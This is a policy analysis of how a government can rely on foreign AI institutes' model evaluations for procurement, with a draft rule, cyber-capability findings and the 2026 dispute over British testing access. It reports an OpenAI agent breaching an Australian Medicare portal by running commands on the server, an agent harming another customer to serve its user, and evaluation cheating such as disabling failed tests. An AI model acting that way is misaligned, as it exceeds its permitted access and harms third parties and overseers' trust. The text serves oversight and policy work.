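### A specimen rule

The tax authority's coding assistant from earlier is the example. The wording is illustrative, and the criteria for listing an institute need a separate document.

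1. This rule covers the purchase of AI models to write or change government software. It does not cover restrictions on sale, public warnings or network defence.
2. A purchase is in Class A if a named employee approves every change before it takes effect. It is in Class B if the system can run commands or change files without such approval.
3. For Class A, the ministry may rely on a listed institute's capability evaluation in software engineering and its safeguard test against misuse by staff. Class B also requires a propensity evaluation of whether the model keeps to its instructions.
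4. The ministry relies only on findings from tests that the institute ran itself. If the model's weights are open, a safeguard finding counts only for a copy that the ministry or its supplier controls.

These clauses still allow officials to treat two suppliers differently without noticing, because nothing in them covers a model that no institute has tested.

### When only one country's models have reports

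That gap matters because of which models CAISI has chosen to evaluate. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (Digital Watch, *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*). CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions. In NIST's announcement, the Commerce Secretary called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI later reported on other Chinese models: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and, in September 2026, GLM-5.3. The focus on China follows from the US government's AI Action Plan, which, CADE notes, mandates federal evaluation of foreign AI systems.

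These reports mostly use American models for comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, is the clearest example. The institutes gave the models 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the American average as 76.2 percent and notes that the American models are unnamed. The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

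UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3, and its overall cyber score comes from the browser test alone, so that score is less certain than the other models' scores. For a relying state, it matters more that the evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability. The assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, but it has no comparable finding about the American models' safeguards.

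Suppose the tax authority is choosing between Kimi K3 and one of those competitors. If it rejects Kimi K3 because of its safeguards and buys the American model because no report criticises that model's safeguards, it has treated missing evidence as good evidence. But consistency does not oblige it to disregard the finding about Kimi K3, or to assume that the American safeguards are just as weak. It has to ask the same question about both models and treat a missing answer in the same way, whichever supplier it concerns. The rule needs another clause:

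5. If no listed institute has tested a model on a required point, the ministry records that point as unknown. It may buy the model for Class A use for up to six months while it seeks the evidence, and may not buy it for Class B use. This applies to every supplier, whatever its country.

Moonshot could fairly object that the clause still favours its rivals, because an institute tested Kimi K3 and found a weakness, while an untested competitor gets six months of sales. The alternative is to treat every unknown as a failure, which would leave a state with few usable reports unable to buy much. Clause 5 allows some unfairness where an employee checks the system's work, but none where the system acts alone. The six-month limit must also be enforced, or a supplier's best strategy would be to avoid being tested.

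Meanwhile, the ministry can look for matching evidence. UK AISI has compared named open-weight and closed models on the same cyber tasks, and found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the narrower ones. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation in federal procurement. Published results from that programme could be the closest match to another government's purchasing decision. China's own testing provides less usable evidence. The research academy CAICT evaluated 15 models from three Chinese companies in 2025, but most of its reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

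The choice of which models to cover can mislead even when every finding is accurate. A minister who hears only that Kimi K3 can attack a weakly defended network may conclude that the danger comes from China. In the same assessment, American models got much further, which is more alarming for a state preparing its defences.

A state may have reasons to distrust Chinese suppliers that no capability test addresses. The House committees, for example, warn of lasting dependence on cheap Chinese models and cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the best ones. If dependence is the concern, the state should make it a separate criterion in the rule rather than present it as a safety finding, and should ask whether an American supplier could also cut off its access.

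### Expiry and reopening

One objection is that fixed rules cannot keep up with new models. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 had overtaken it by late July, and by mid-September CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable. A rule that named models, or set a limit relative to the best open model, would have been out of date twice in about three months.

The objection is strong against categories defined by model or by score, but much weaker against those defined by use and autonomy. A category based on whether an employee approves each change applies to GLM-5.3 just as it did to GLM-5.2. The evidence, however, does become outdated. Even if the ministry keeps the exact version the institute tested, people may find better ways to draw out its abilities, so an old finding that it could not do something becomes less reliable.

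WHO's life-cycle approach deals with a slower version of this problem. An authority that relied on a foreign assessment for a medicine's first approval should use similar reliance for later changes, provided the product remains the same. This also keeps the two countries from gradually accepting different versions. In AI the foreign institute may never test the update, and then there is nothing new to rely on. WHO calls for periodic reviews of reliance but sets no interval, and IMDRF advises regulators to keep the freedom to change a programme or end it. The dates below are therefore a matter of judgement:

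6. The ministry stops relying on a finding six months after the institute published it, unless an official confirms in writing that it still holds.
7. An official re-examines the finding within ten working days if:
   - the developer releases a new version for this use;
   - the system gains new tools or permissions;
   - the developer or supplier changes the safeguards, or releases the weights;
   - a serious incident casts doubt on the finding;
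   - the institute corrects or withdraws its report.
8. During re-examination, Class A use may continue. Class B use reverts to Class A.
9. This rule expires after twelve months unless the minister renews it.

Six months would be too long for some other decisions. The Decoder reports that UK AISI has estimated that open-weight models trail the closed frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. A state that assumes only closed models can carry out a certain attack when planning its defences should revisit that assumption after about four months.

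The incident condition should reopen a decision only when the incident is relevant to it. If every alarming headline reopened every decision, officials would soon stop taking the condition seriously. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, attackers breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Any state should reopen its network defence plans after such news. But the breaches are evidence of what attackers can do with the model, and the tax authority can learn little from them about how the model behaves when an employee asks for help with a spreadsheet.

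Someone also has to notice when a condition has occurred. A ministry that buys a model can use the contract to require reports of new versions, tools and safeguards. A ministry that has issued a warning about a model it doesn't buy has no such contract, so it will have to assign an employee to watch the developer's announcements.

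## Choosing which foreign institute to rely on

The specimen rule for the tax authority's coding assistant accepts findings only from a listed institute, so the ministry has to draw up a list. WHO recommends that an authority publish its list of reference authorities and the criteria it used to choose them. A small drug regulator hardly needs to justify trusting the European Medicines Agency, but the oldest AI institutes date from 2023. A supplier that loses a contract over an institute's finding can reasonably ask why the ministry trusts that institute.

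### What WHO asks of a reference authority

WHO expects the reference authority to have and maintain the competence its work requires. The authority should operate within a robust, transparent regulatory system based on international standards. It should have a well-functioning quality management system, which usually means written procedures, checks by a second person and a routine for correcting mistakes. WHO suggests the use of international standards, long-standing international recognition, proximity, and medical products common to both countries as possible criteria for the list.

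Some of these criteria do not suit AI. No AI institute has long-standing recognition yet. Proximity probably helps in medicine because neighbouring countries often share diseases and climates, but a neighbour's AI institute is more useful than a distant one only if it tests in the ministry's language or covers the models sold in the ministry's country. Having products in common matters as much in AI as in medicine, because a purchasing department has little use for findings about a model that nobody in the country can buy.

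WHO adds that the system relied on should meet or exceed the standards that the relying authority itself applies. Any institute would meet this condition for a ministry with no testing standards of its own, so the ministry has to take its standard from elsewhere. WHO allows for this by advising that differences in standards need not prevent reliance, particularly where the relying authority has limited capacity, but that it is good practice to choose authorities that apply international standards.

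Before medicines regulators read a reference authority's work, they can also check whether anyone independent has assessed that authority. WHO benchmarks national regulators and designates some as WHO-listed authorities. Its guidance also mentions accreditation to international standards, the single-audit programme for medical devices and an international scheme for inspectors. An official considering a foreign AI institute should ask it who outside its own government has examined its procedures, and record the answer in the list.

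Membership of the International Network, described earlier, does not answer that question. Medicine has a precedent for judging regulators by membership, since WHO's glossary defines a "stringent regulatory authority" by its membership of, or ties to, an international harmonisation council as of October 2015. But those regulators had long records that anyone could check, which the AI institutes do not yet have. Accreditation may come to private testers before it comes to the institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the UK Accreditation Service certify commercial evaluation firms against requirements that the British institute would help to write. This would not provide a check on the institute itself.

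Where no outside assessment is available, a ministry can build trust gradually. WHO suggests that authorities start with lower-risk products and exchange reports before moving on to shared work. In October 2026 Britain and Canada said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. A state without an institute has less to offer in such exchanges, but it can still start with decisions where a wrong finding would do little damage.

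### How far evaluators agree on good practice

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is the closest thing to an international standard. The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed this best-practice document around July 2026. It advises third-party evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade, often with another language model as the judge. Most of these tests are capability evaluations.

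Much of the advice concerns elicitation. If evaluators try out prompts and settings on the same questions they later report, they may fit the prompts to those questions and so overstate what the model can do on new ones. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but keeping the sets separate is essential.

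The Network also wants evaluators to run each question several times and check a sample of an AI judge's grades against human judgements. It wants them to read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as searching for the answers online or disabling a failed test. Comparing results with the developer's published scores can reveal that a hosting company has supplied a degraded version of the model. An institute that follows these practices is less likely to make elementary mistakes, though it can still be wrong.

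The document leaves out most of what a relying state needs. It does not cover tests of AI agents, safeguard tests, propensity evaluations, human uplift studies, assessments that require an expert to judge the model's work, the design of new tests, or the interpretation of results. It gives no agreed method for two of the three kinds of test the tax authority wants. An assistant that runs commands by itself is also an agent, and the Network says only that many of its practices apply to agents and refers evaluators to other guidance. The simulated network attack that the British and American institutes used to test Kimi K3 is also an agent test.

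American guidance fills some of these gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft applies to agent systems as well as language models, and its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks, though CAISI expects to write further guidance for other kinds of test. NIST acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

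An official should not count the two documents as separate endorsements of the same methods. The Network built its document on NIST's and still linked to the draft version of NIST's document. When the Network's members published an earlier list of agreed practices in February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) noted that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The methods may be sound, but much of the agreement comes from the same American source.

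The EU's requirement is more general. As the Network points out, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the score reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the score holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility (another team can obtain the same score).

Researchers are also looking for wider agreement. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices, with two reviewers at each step. The review became the starting point for a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts rates proposals over several rounds and sees the group's earlier answers in between. The review's stated limitations are that it drew on highly cited work, which may under-represent newer ideas, and relied on subjective judgement. Even if the experts strongly agreed, an official would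 learn only what they recommend and would still have to find out whether a particular institute does it.

### Six criteria for the list

The criteria below are inferences from WHO's requirements and from the gaps in the technical guidance.

*Access to models.* An institute may obtain a model through a voluntary agreement, under a law that compels the developer to cooperate, or by downloading open weights. A voluntary agreement can give the institute early access, but it lasts only as long as the developer is willing. A legal power is more secure, though it may apply only once the model is on the market. With open weights, the developer cannot withdraw the model once the institute has downloaded it.

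*Independence.* An institute that needs developers' goodwill has a reason not to embarrass them, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, has raised a similar concern about ARIA, a British research agency. She asked what conflict-of-interest assessment was done before ARIA's chair was allowed to stay on while taking a senior role at Anthropic. A ministry could ask an institute how it handles conflicts of interest and whether a developer can block publication.

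The institute's own government has interests too. According to NIST, CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values" and will continue to advocate for US interests there. It is helpful that NIST says this openly, and these interests do not make CAISI's measurements wrong. A government's interests are more likely to affect which models an institute tests and how it announces the results than the score on a defined task, so the official can use the score and ignore the press release.

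*Methods.* The Network's practices are a reasonable minimum for automated tests. They offer little help with agents, safeguards and propensity, so the institute should be able to explain its own method for testing these. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the British institute's open-source evaluation framework. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it could affect all of them, so agreement between two institutes that use Inspect is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

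*Coverage.* Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of British parliamentary answers, lists the UK institute's concerns as risks with serious security implications, including cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and autonomous capabilities. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, the minister told Parliament that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. A welfare ministry worried about discrimination should therefore rely on a different institute, even if the UK one is good at cyber tests. WHO's guidance allows an authority to qualify a foreign regulator for just one function, and a list of AI institutes should likewise name the domain for which each one qualifies.

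*Publication record.* A ministry can rely on an institute's reports only if it can read them. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports, though it would continue to evaluate models internally. CAISI later published reports on two Chinese models, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September, but these are not evidence that it can still publish a critical finding about an American model.

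*Correction of errors.* An institute should announce changes to its findings and keep the earlier version available. UK AISI and CAISI updated their Kimi K3 assessment after three weeks, which is a good sign. The ministry should also ask how outsiders can report mistakes and how quickly the institute replies, but it should not expect too much. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the UK institute's director that his House of Commons committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite until September, when it was offered a date in the parliamentary recess. A foreign ministry has far less influence than a committee of the institute's own parliament.

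The table applies the six criteria to the British, American and European bodies and to Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has less funding than the British body. "Ask" marks a point the ministry should settle with the institute before listing it.

| Criterion | UK AISI | CAISI (United States) | European AI Office | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements; no power to compel | Voluntary submission by developers; open weights for Chinese models | Legal powers over providers, mainly after release | Open weights for GLM-5.3; ask about closed models |
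| Independence | Needs developers' goodwill; part of the Cabinet Office | Needs developers' cooperation; openly promotes US interests | Regulates the developers; part of the European Commission | Government body; needs no developer's consent to test open weights |
| Methods | Took part in the Network's document; publishes its own software | Wrote the draft on which the Network built | Took part in the Network's document; ask about its own tests | Took part in the Network's document; ask about its own tests |
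| Coverage | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, autonomy, safeguards | Cyber, software, mathematics, science, some safeguards | Systemic risks under the AI Act | Cyber, in its GLM-5.3 evaluation |
| Publication record | Reports on open and closed models | Mostly reports on Chinese models | Ask for an evaluation that it ran itself | Evaluation of GLM-5.3, October 2026 |
| Correction of errors | Updated the joint Kimi K3 assessment | Updated the joint Kimi K3 assessment | Ask | Ask |

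On this evidence, a ministry could list UK AISI for cyber capability and safeguards. It could list CAISI for software engineering, the capability test the tax authority needs, with a note that most of CAISI's reports cover Chinese models. Japan's institute could serve as a second source on open-weight models in cybersecurity. The European AI Office has the strongest legal position, but its power to test models does not show that it has experience testing them, so the ministry should wait to list it until it has read one of the office's own evaluations.

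The specimen rule requires a propensity evaluation for a system able to run commands unprompted, and none of the four institutes is an obvious source for one. Clause 5 would therefore bar the purchase for that use. Adding less suitable institutes to the list would not solve this problem.

### The dispute over British access in 2026

Voluntary access worked well for most of the UK institute's existence. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

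By then the US government had shown that it could cut off foreign users. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a letter to the company requiring a licence for any export, and calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office describes eighteen days of private negotiation over a security concern that the department did not disclose at first and officials later called a narrow jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham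 House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The administration also made informal requests. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, later reported that lists of early users would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government gives no such approvals and that companies take part voluntarily. A company might doubt that it was free to refuse, because a competitor's models had just been shut down worldwide.

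Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and said that comparable American organisations had access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of pre-release access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the institute's explanation that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete also wrote that the institute talked to Anthropic and other companies daily and had long-standing arrangements to test their models.

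On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier.

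Politico relied on two unnamed sources, but a British official confirmed its report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. A Greek account of the Politico story, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, notes that Anthropic had earlier said it was working with the US government to extend Mythos 5.1 to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

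The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report but noted that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to Reuters. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* credits Narayan's lobbying for the reversal, while Narayan pointed to a recent gathering of ministers and technology executives with King Charles.

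Narayan's statement confirms less than the headlines suggest. Google was not one of the companies in the reported request, and The Indian Express notes that he did not identify all the models under evaluation, so his statement does not establish whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that testing would continue.

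In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access had returned after 17 days, but that the institute could no longer take it for granted. That figure counts the days between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The institute had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when the first story appeared, so it lost access to that model for longer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that giving the institute power to compel access would require legislation. In December enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was pursuing an international AI pact for Britain's year leading the G20, and that he would need American and Chinese agreement. A pact might eventually protect the institute's access, but a ministry cannot plan on it.

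### Relying on British findings after the dispute

The episode is not a reason to remove UK AISI from the list. The institute's staff and methods did not get worse in September, and its reports on models it had already tested are as reliable as before. The episode changed the chance that the institute will have a report on the next model. A ministry should therefore assess the institute's access for each model and record its competence separately.

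In the same letter, De Zoete answered the charge that his institute was losing its place. He pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted by Mint. This largely resolves the concern for a state preparing its defences, which mainly needs to know what the most capable models can do and can learn that from Astra even if a rival model goes untested. It helps a ministry buying Claude Opus 5.5 much less, because a test of an OpenAI product cannot show how well Anthropic's safeguards work.

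The Astra test also predates the Politico report. The test is consistent with the American official's claim that every new frontier model goes to US testers first, provided that the Americans finished in time for the British to start before release. If that is the arrangement, the British institute may keep its access but have less time for each test. A relying state should ask how long the institute had with the model, because a hurried test is more likely to miss an ability.

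If no British report appears, officials record the point as unknown, as the specimen rule requires. Much of the gap may be temporary, because the institute can buy access once a developer sells the model publicly, though probably without the option of switching off the safeguards. The gap lasts longest for a model like Mythos 5.1 that never goes on general sale, but a foreign ministry is unlikely to be able to buy such a model anyway.

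Listing a second institute is a sensible precaution only if no single decision could stop both. CAISI is a poor backup for UK AISI on American models, because the American government can limit both what the British institute receives and what CAISI publishes. The European AI Office's access has a separate legal basis, but its powers apply mainly after release and might not reach a model offered only to American organisations. TNW's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that in June, American security companies kept their access to an early version of Mythos while a European agency remained without it. Japan's institute is a real alternative for open-weight models, but there may be no independent backup for closed American models before release.

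Smaller states have little say in these decisions. In *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026), the head of South Korea's institute said that delegates at the Network's July meeting in Seoul called for the US government to share relevant information earlier, before it took similar action again. He also warned that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a disadvantage. Britain recovered its access through ministers who could raise the matter in Washington, but a country that only reads British reports cannot count on Washington listening to it in the same way.

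It has some influence as a customer. A ministry can state in its tender that the supplier must let a listed institute test the version on offer, with the safeguards both on and off, before the contract begins. A large developer may ignore a small buyer's condition, but including it takes little effort. Because the condition applies to a model already on sale, the supplier could not refuse merely because the US government wanted to test the model before its release.

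## The expertise a relying state still needs

A ministry gains little from having a listed institute test a product if none of its own staff can interpret the result. WHO's competence principle therefore applies to the relying authority too. The authority usually has to involve senior staff, managers and experts, and it should keep its own scientific expertise for tasks it does not delegate.

WHO also expects reliance to cost money before it saves any. The authority has to write procedures, train staff and build links with foreign regulators, and it may review some products alongside them until it trusts their work. A medicines regulator can often recover part of this cost through application fees. An AI ministry has no applicants to charge, so it has to pay for this work from its own budget.

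### A minimum team

WHO gives no staff numbers. The roles and hours below are estimates for a state that makes a handful of these decisions a year.

| Role | Questions this person must be able to answer | Time (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reader | What did the institute test, and how hard did it try to bring out the model's abilities? What did it leave out? What should we ask it? | Full time |
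| Security specialist | Which of our systems have the kind of weakness that the model exploited? Would we notice an attack, and could we stop it? | Full time |
| Lawyer | Which law lets us act on this finding? May we receive confidential results? How soon must a supplier tell us about an incident? | Half time |
| Sector expert | What would staff use the model for? Who suffers if it is wrong? Does the test resemble the work? | Half time, on loan from the ministry that will use the model |

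The evaluation reader will probably be the hardest to find. She should have experience running AI tests, because people who have run them know where they go wrong. She also needs to know enough statistics to tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

A relying state needs a security specialist to turn general findings into instructions for its own systems. Around the beginning of December 2026, the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its most advanced cyber test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to disconnect any system that does not need the internet and to take old systems offline, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Another government can easily copy that advice, but it needs someone who knows its networks to decide which systems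 to disconnect.

In April 2026 Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), similarly interpreted foreign findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos for local defenders. The model had often stalled where a network was divided into segments, particularly between office computers and the systems that run physical equipment. The agency concluded that existing defences, if properly installed, still slow AI-enabled attacks, and a network manager can act on that conclusion without reading the evaluation.

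A government that has officials with AI in their titles may still not have such a team. Australia required 106 agencies to name a chief AI officer from their existing staff by July 2026, and all but two met the deadline, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). The finance department told agencies that these officers need not be technical experts and that their main job was "pushing opportunity". Other officials monitor risk, though in small agencies one person may do both jobs. An official whose main job is to promote AI should not also decide whether a foreign report is a reason not to buy a model.

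The best cost comparison is Australia's new AI Safety Institute. Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, according to *Kate Conroy appointed inaugural general manager of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2026), an unsigned web article and a weak source. The team above amounts to three full-time posts. Assuming each costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, the team would cost A$750,000 a year, about a tenth of the institute's annual budget. Training and paid access to models would be extra.

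A team this small could stop functioning if one person leaves, and AI companies will be competing for the same people. The security specialist should therefore also learn to read evaluations. WHO recommends staff visits and exchanges to build skills, and these may become easier to arrange. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is opening up the British institute's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

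### The Medicare portal incident

The team's other job is to find out what AI systems are doing in its own country. An incident in Australia shows what can happen when a government depends on a developer for that information.

Services Australia, a government agency, publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, through an online portal. Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this account, based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's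 public models. OpenAI was training its models at the time to answer questions about Australian health data and spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

OpenAI later explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

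OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It notified Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. On 15 September, agency staff confirmed the flaw was real. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

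Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. He called it unacceptable and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated statistics. On 29 September the company apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

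In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and described new internal measures against rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that month that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. For now, they can choose whether to disclose a breach, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports. The committee's chair and deputy chair then wrote to Albanese to recommend independent safety audits and clear reporting deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

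On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies, but it did not publish the findings, which leaves at least one point unsettled. Officials said in September that the agent had visited three other government websites only to read public information. But the Prime Minister's media release in November described an agent that had "infiltrated government websites", in the plural, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

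### What a foreign evaluation could have told Canberra

A report on this agent probably did not exist in June, because institutes that test before release usually receive a model when the developer is preparing to launch it, and this one was still in training. A report on the safeguards of OpenAI's public models might even have misled the Australian government, because the agent ran without those safeguards.

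Evaluations of earlier models could have given a general warning. If they had shown that an agent could exploit flaws in web software and often looked for a way around a refusal, Services Australia would have had good reason to check its public portals for flaws, including portals that held nothing secret.

No institute abroad could have known that this portal had such a flaw, that OpenAI was training models on questions about Australian health spending, or that an email about a breach would wait in a public inbox. The national audit office came closer in 2024, when it found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The auditors did not predict a breach by an AI agent, but an official who had read their report alongside a foreign evaluation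 would have known to look first at Services Australia.

### Work that cannot come from abroad

*Incident reporting.* The AI Safety Institute heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine to pass the report on. A relying state can cheaply shorten its own part of the delay by giving developers an address that someone watches day and night, and by requiring staff to forward any report about an AI agent to the team the same day.

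The developer's delay is harder to reduce. A government can set a reporting deadline by contract if it buys from the company, but otherwise it needs a law. The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting. It also suggested exploring protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, to give them less reason to keep quiet. A reporting deadline doesn't shorten the weeks before the developer notices an intrusion, so the state has to be able to detect intrusions itself. Albanese said in September that investigators would ask why government systems had missed this one.

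Australia already had a capable cyber agency, an AI Safety Institute and officials responsible for AI risk, and still found out late, so a relying state should not expect too much from three more posts. But part of the failure was that the right people did not hear from each other, and a small team can fix that. Its lawyer could also make sure that someone reports the incident to the police. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation by November because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

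Minor incidents are worth recording too. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what he had asked for, and could not undo the change. The agency used the case to advise people to give agents only low-risk tasks. For incidents abroad, the team can use free sources such as the AI Incident Database, which has an entry on the Medicare portal. That entry is based on published reports, though, so no one could have learned of the incident from the database before the disclosure.

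*Knowledge of where models are used.* When a foreign institute reports a fault, the team must find out who in its own country uses the model. Public registers help with this. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* (2025) names an official who oversees the agency's high-risk uses of AI. But such a register would not have helped in June, because the agent belonged to OpenAI and the agency had never deployed it. The team therefore also needs a list of government systems that other parties' agents can reach over the internet.

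*Contact with developers.* Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach weeks earlier, but the government was still waiting for formal notice. A minister's meeting is a poor substitute for a working contact between the security specialist and her counterpart at the company. She should have a name and telephone number for each developer whose models the country uses, and should check once or twice a year that someone answers.

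### Whether such a state still needs to rely

A state with people this capable could arguably run its own tests and stop relying on anyone. Running a test can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the British test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens, the units developers use to price a model's work.

The $50 does not include the cost of building the test. The British institute had expected to use the test for several months, but the model solved it when first tested, so the institute now needs a harder one. The institute tested a version without the public model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A ministry that bought ordinary access would mostly learn how often the public version refuses. Reading the British report and sending the institute a list of questions takes one person a few days.

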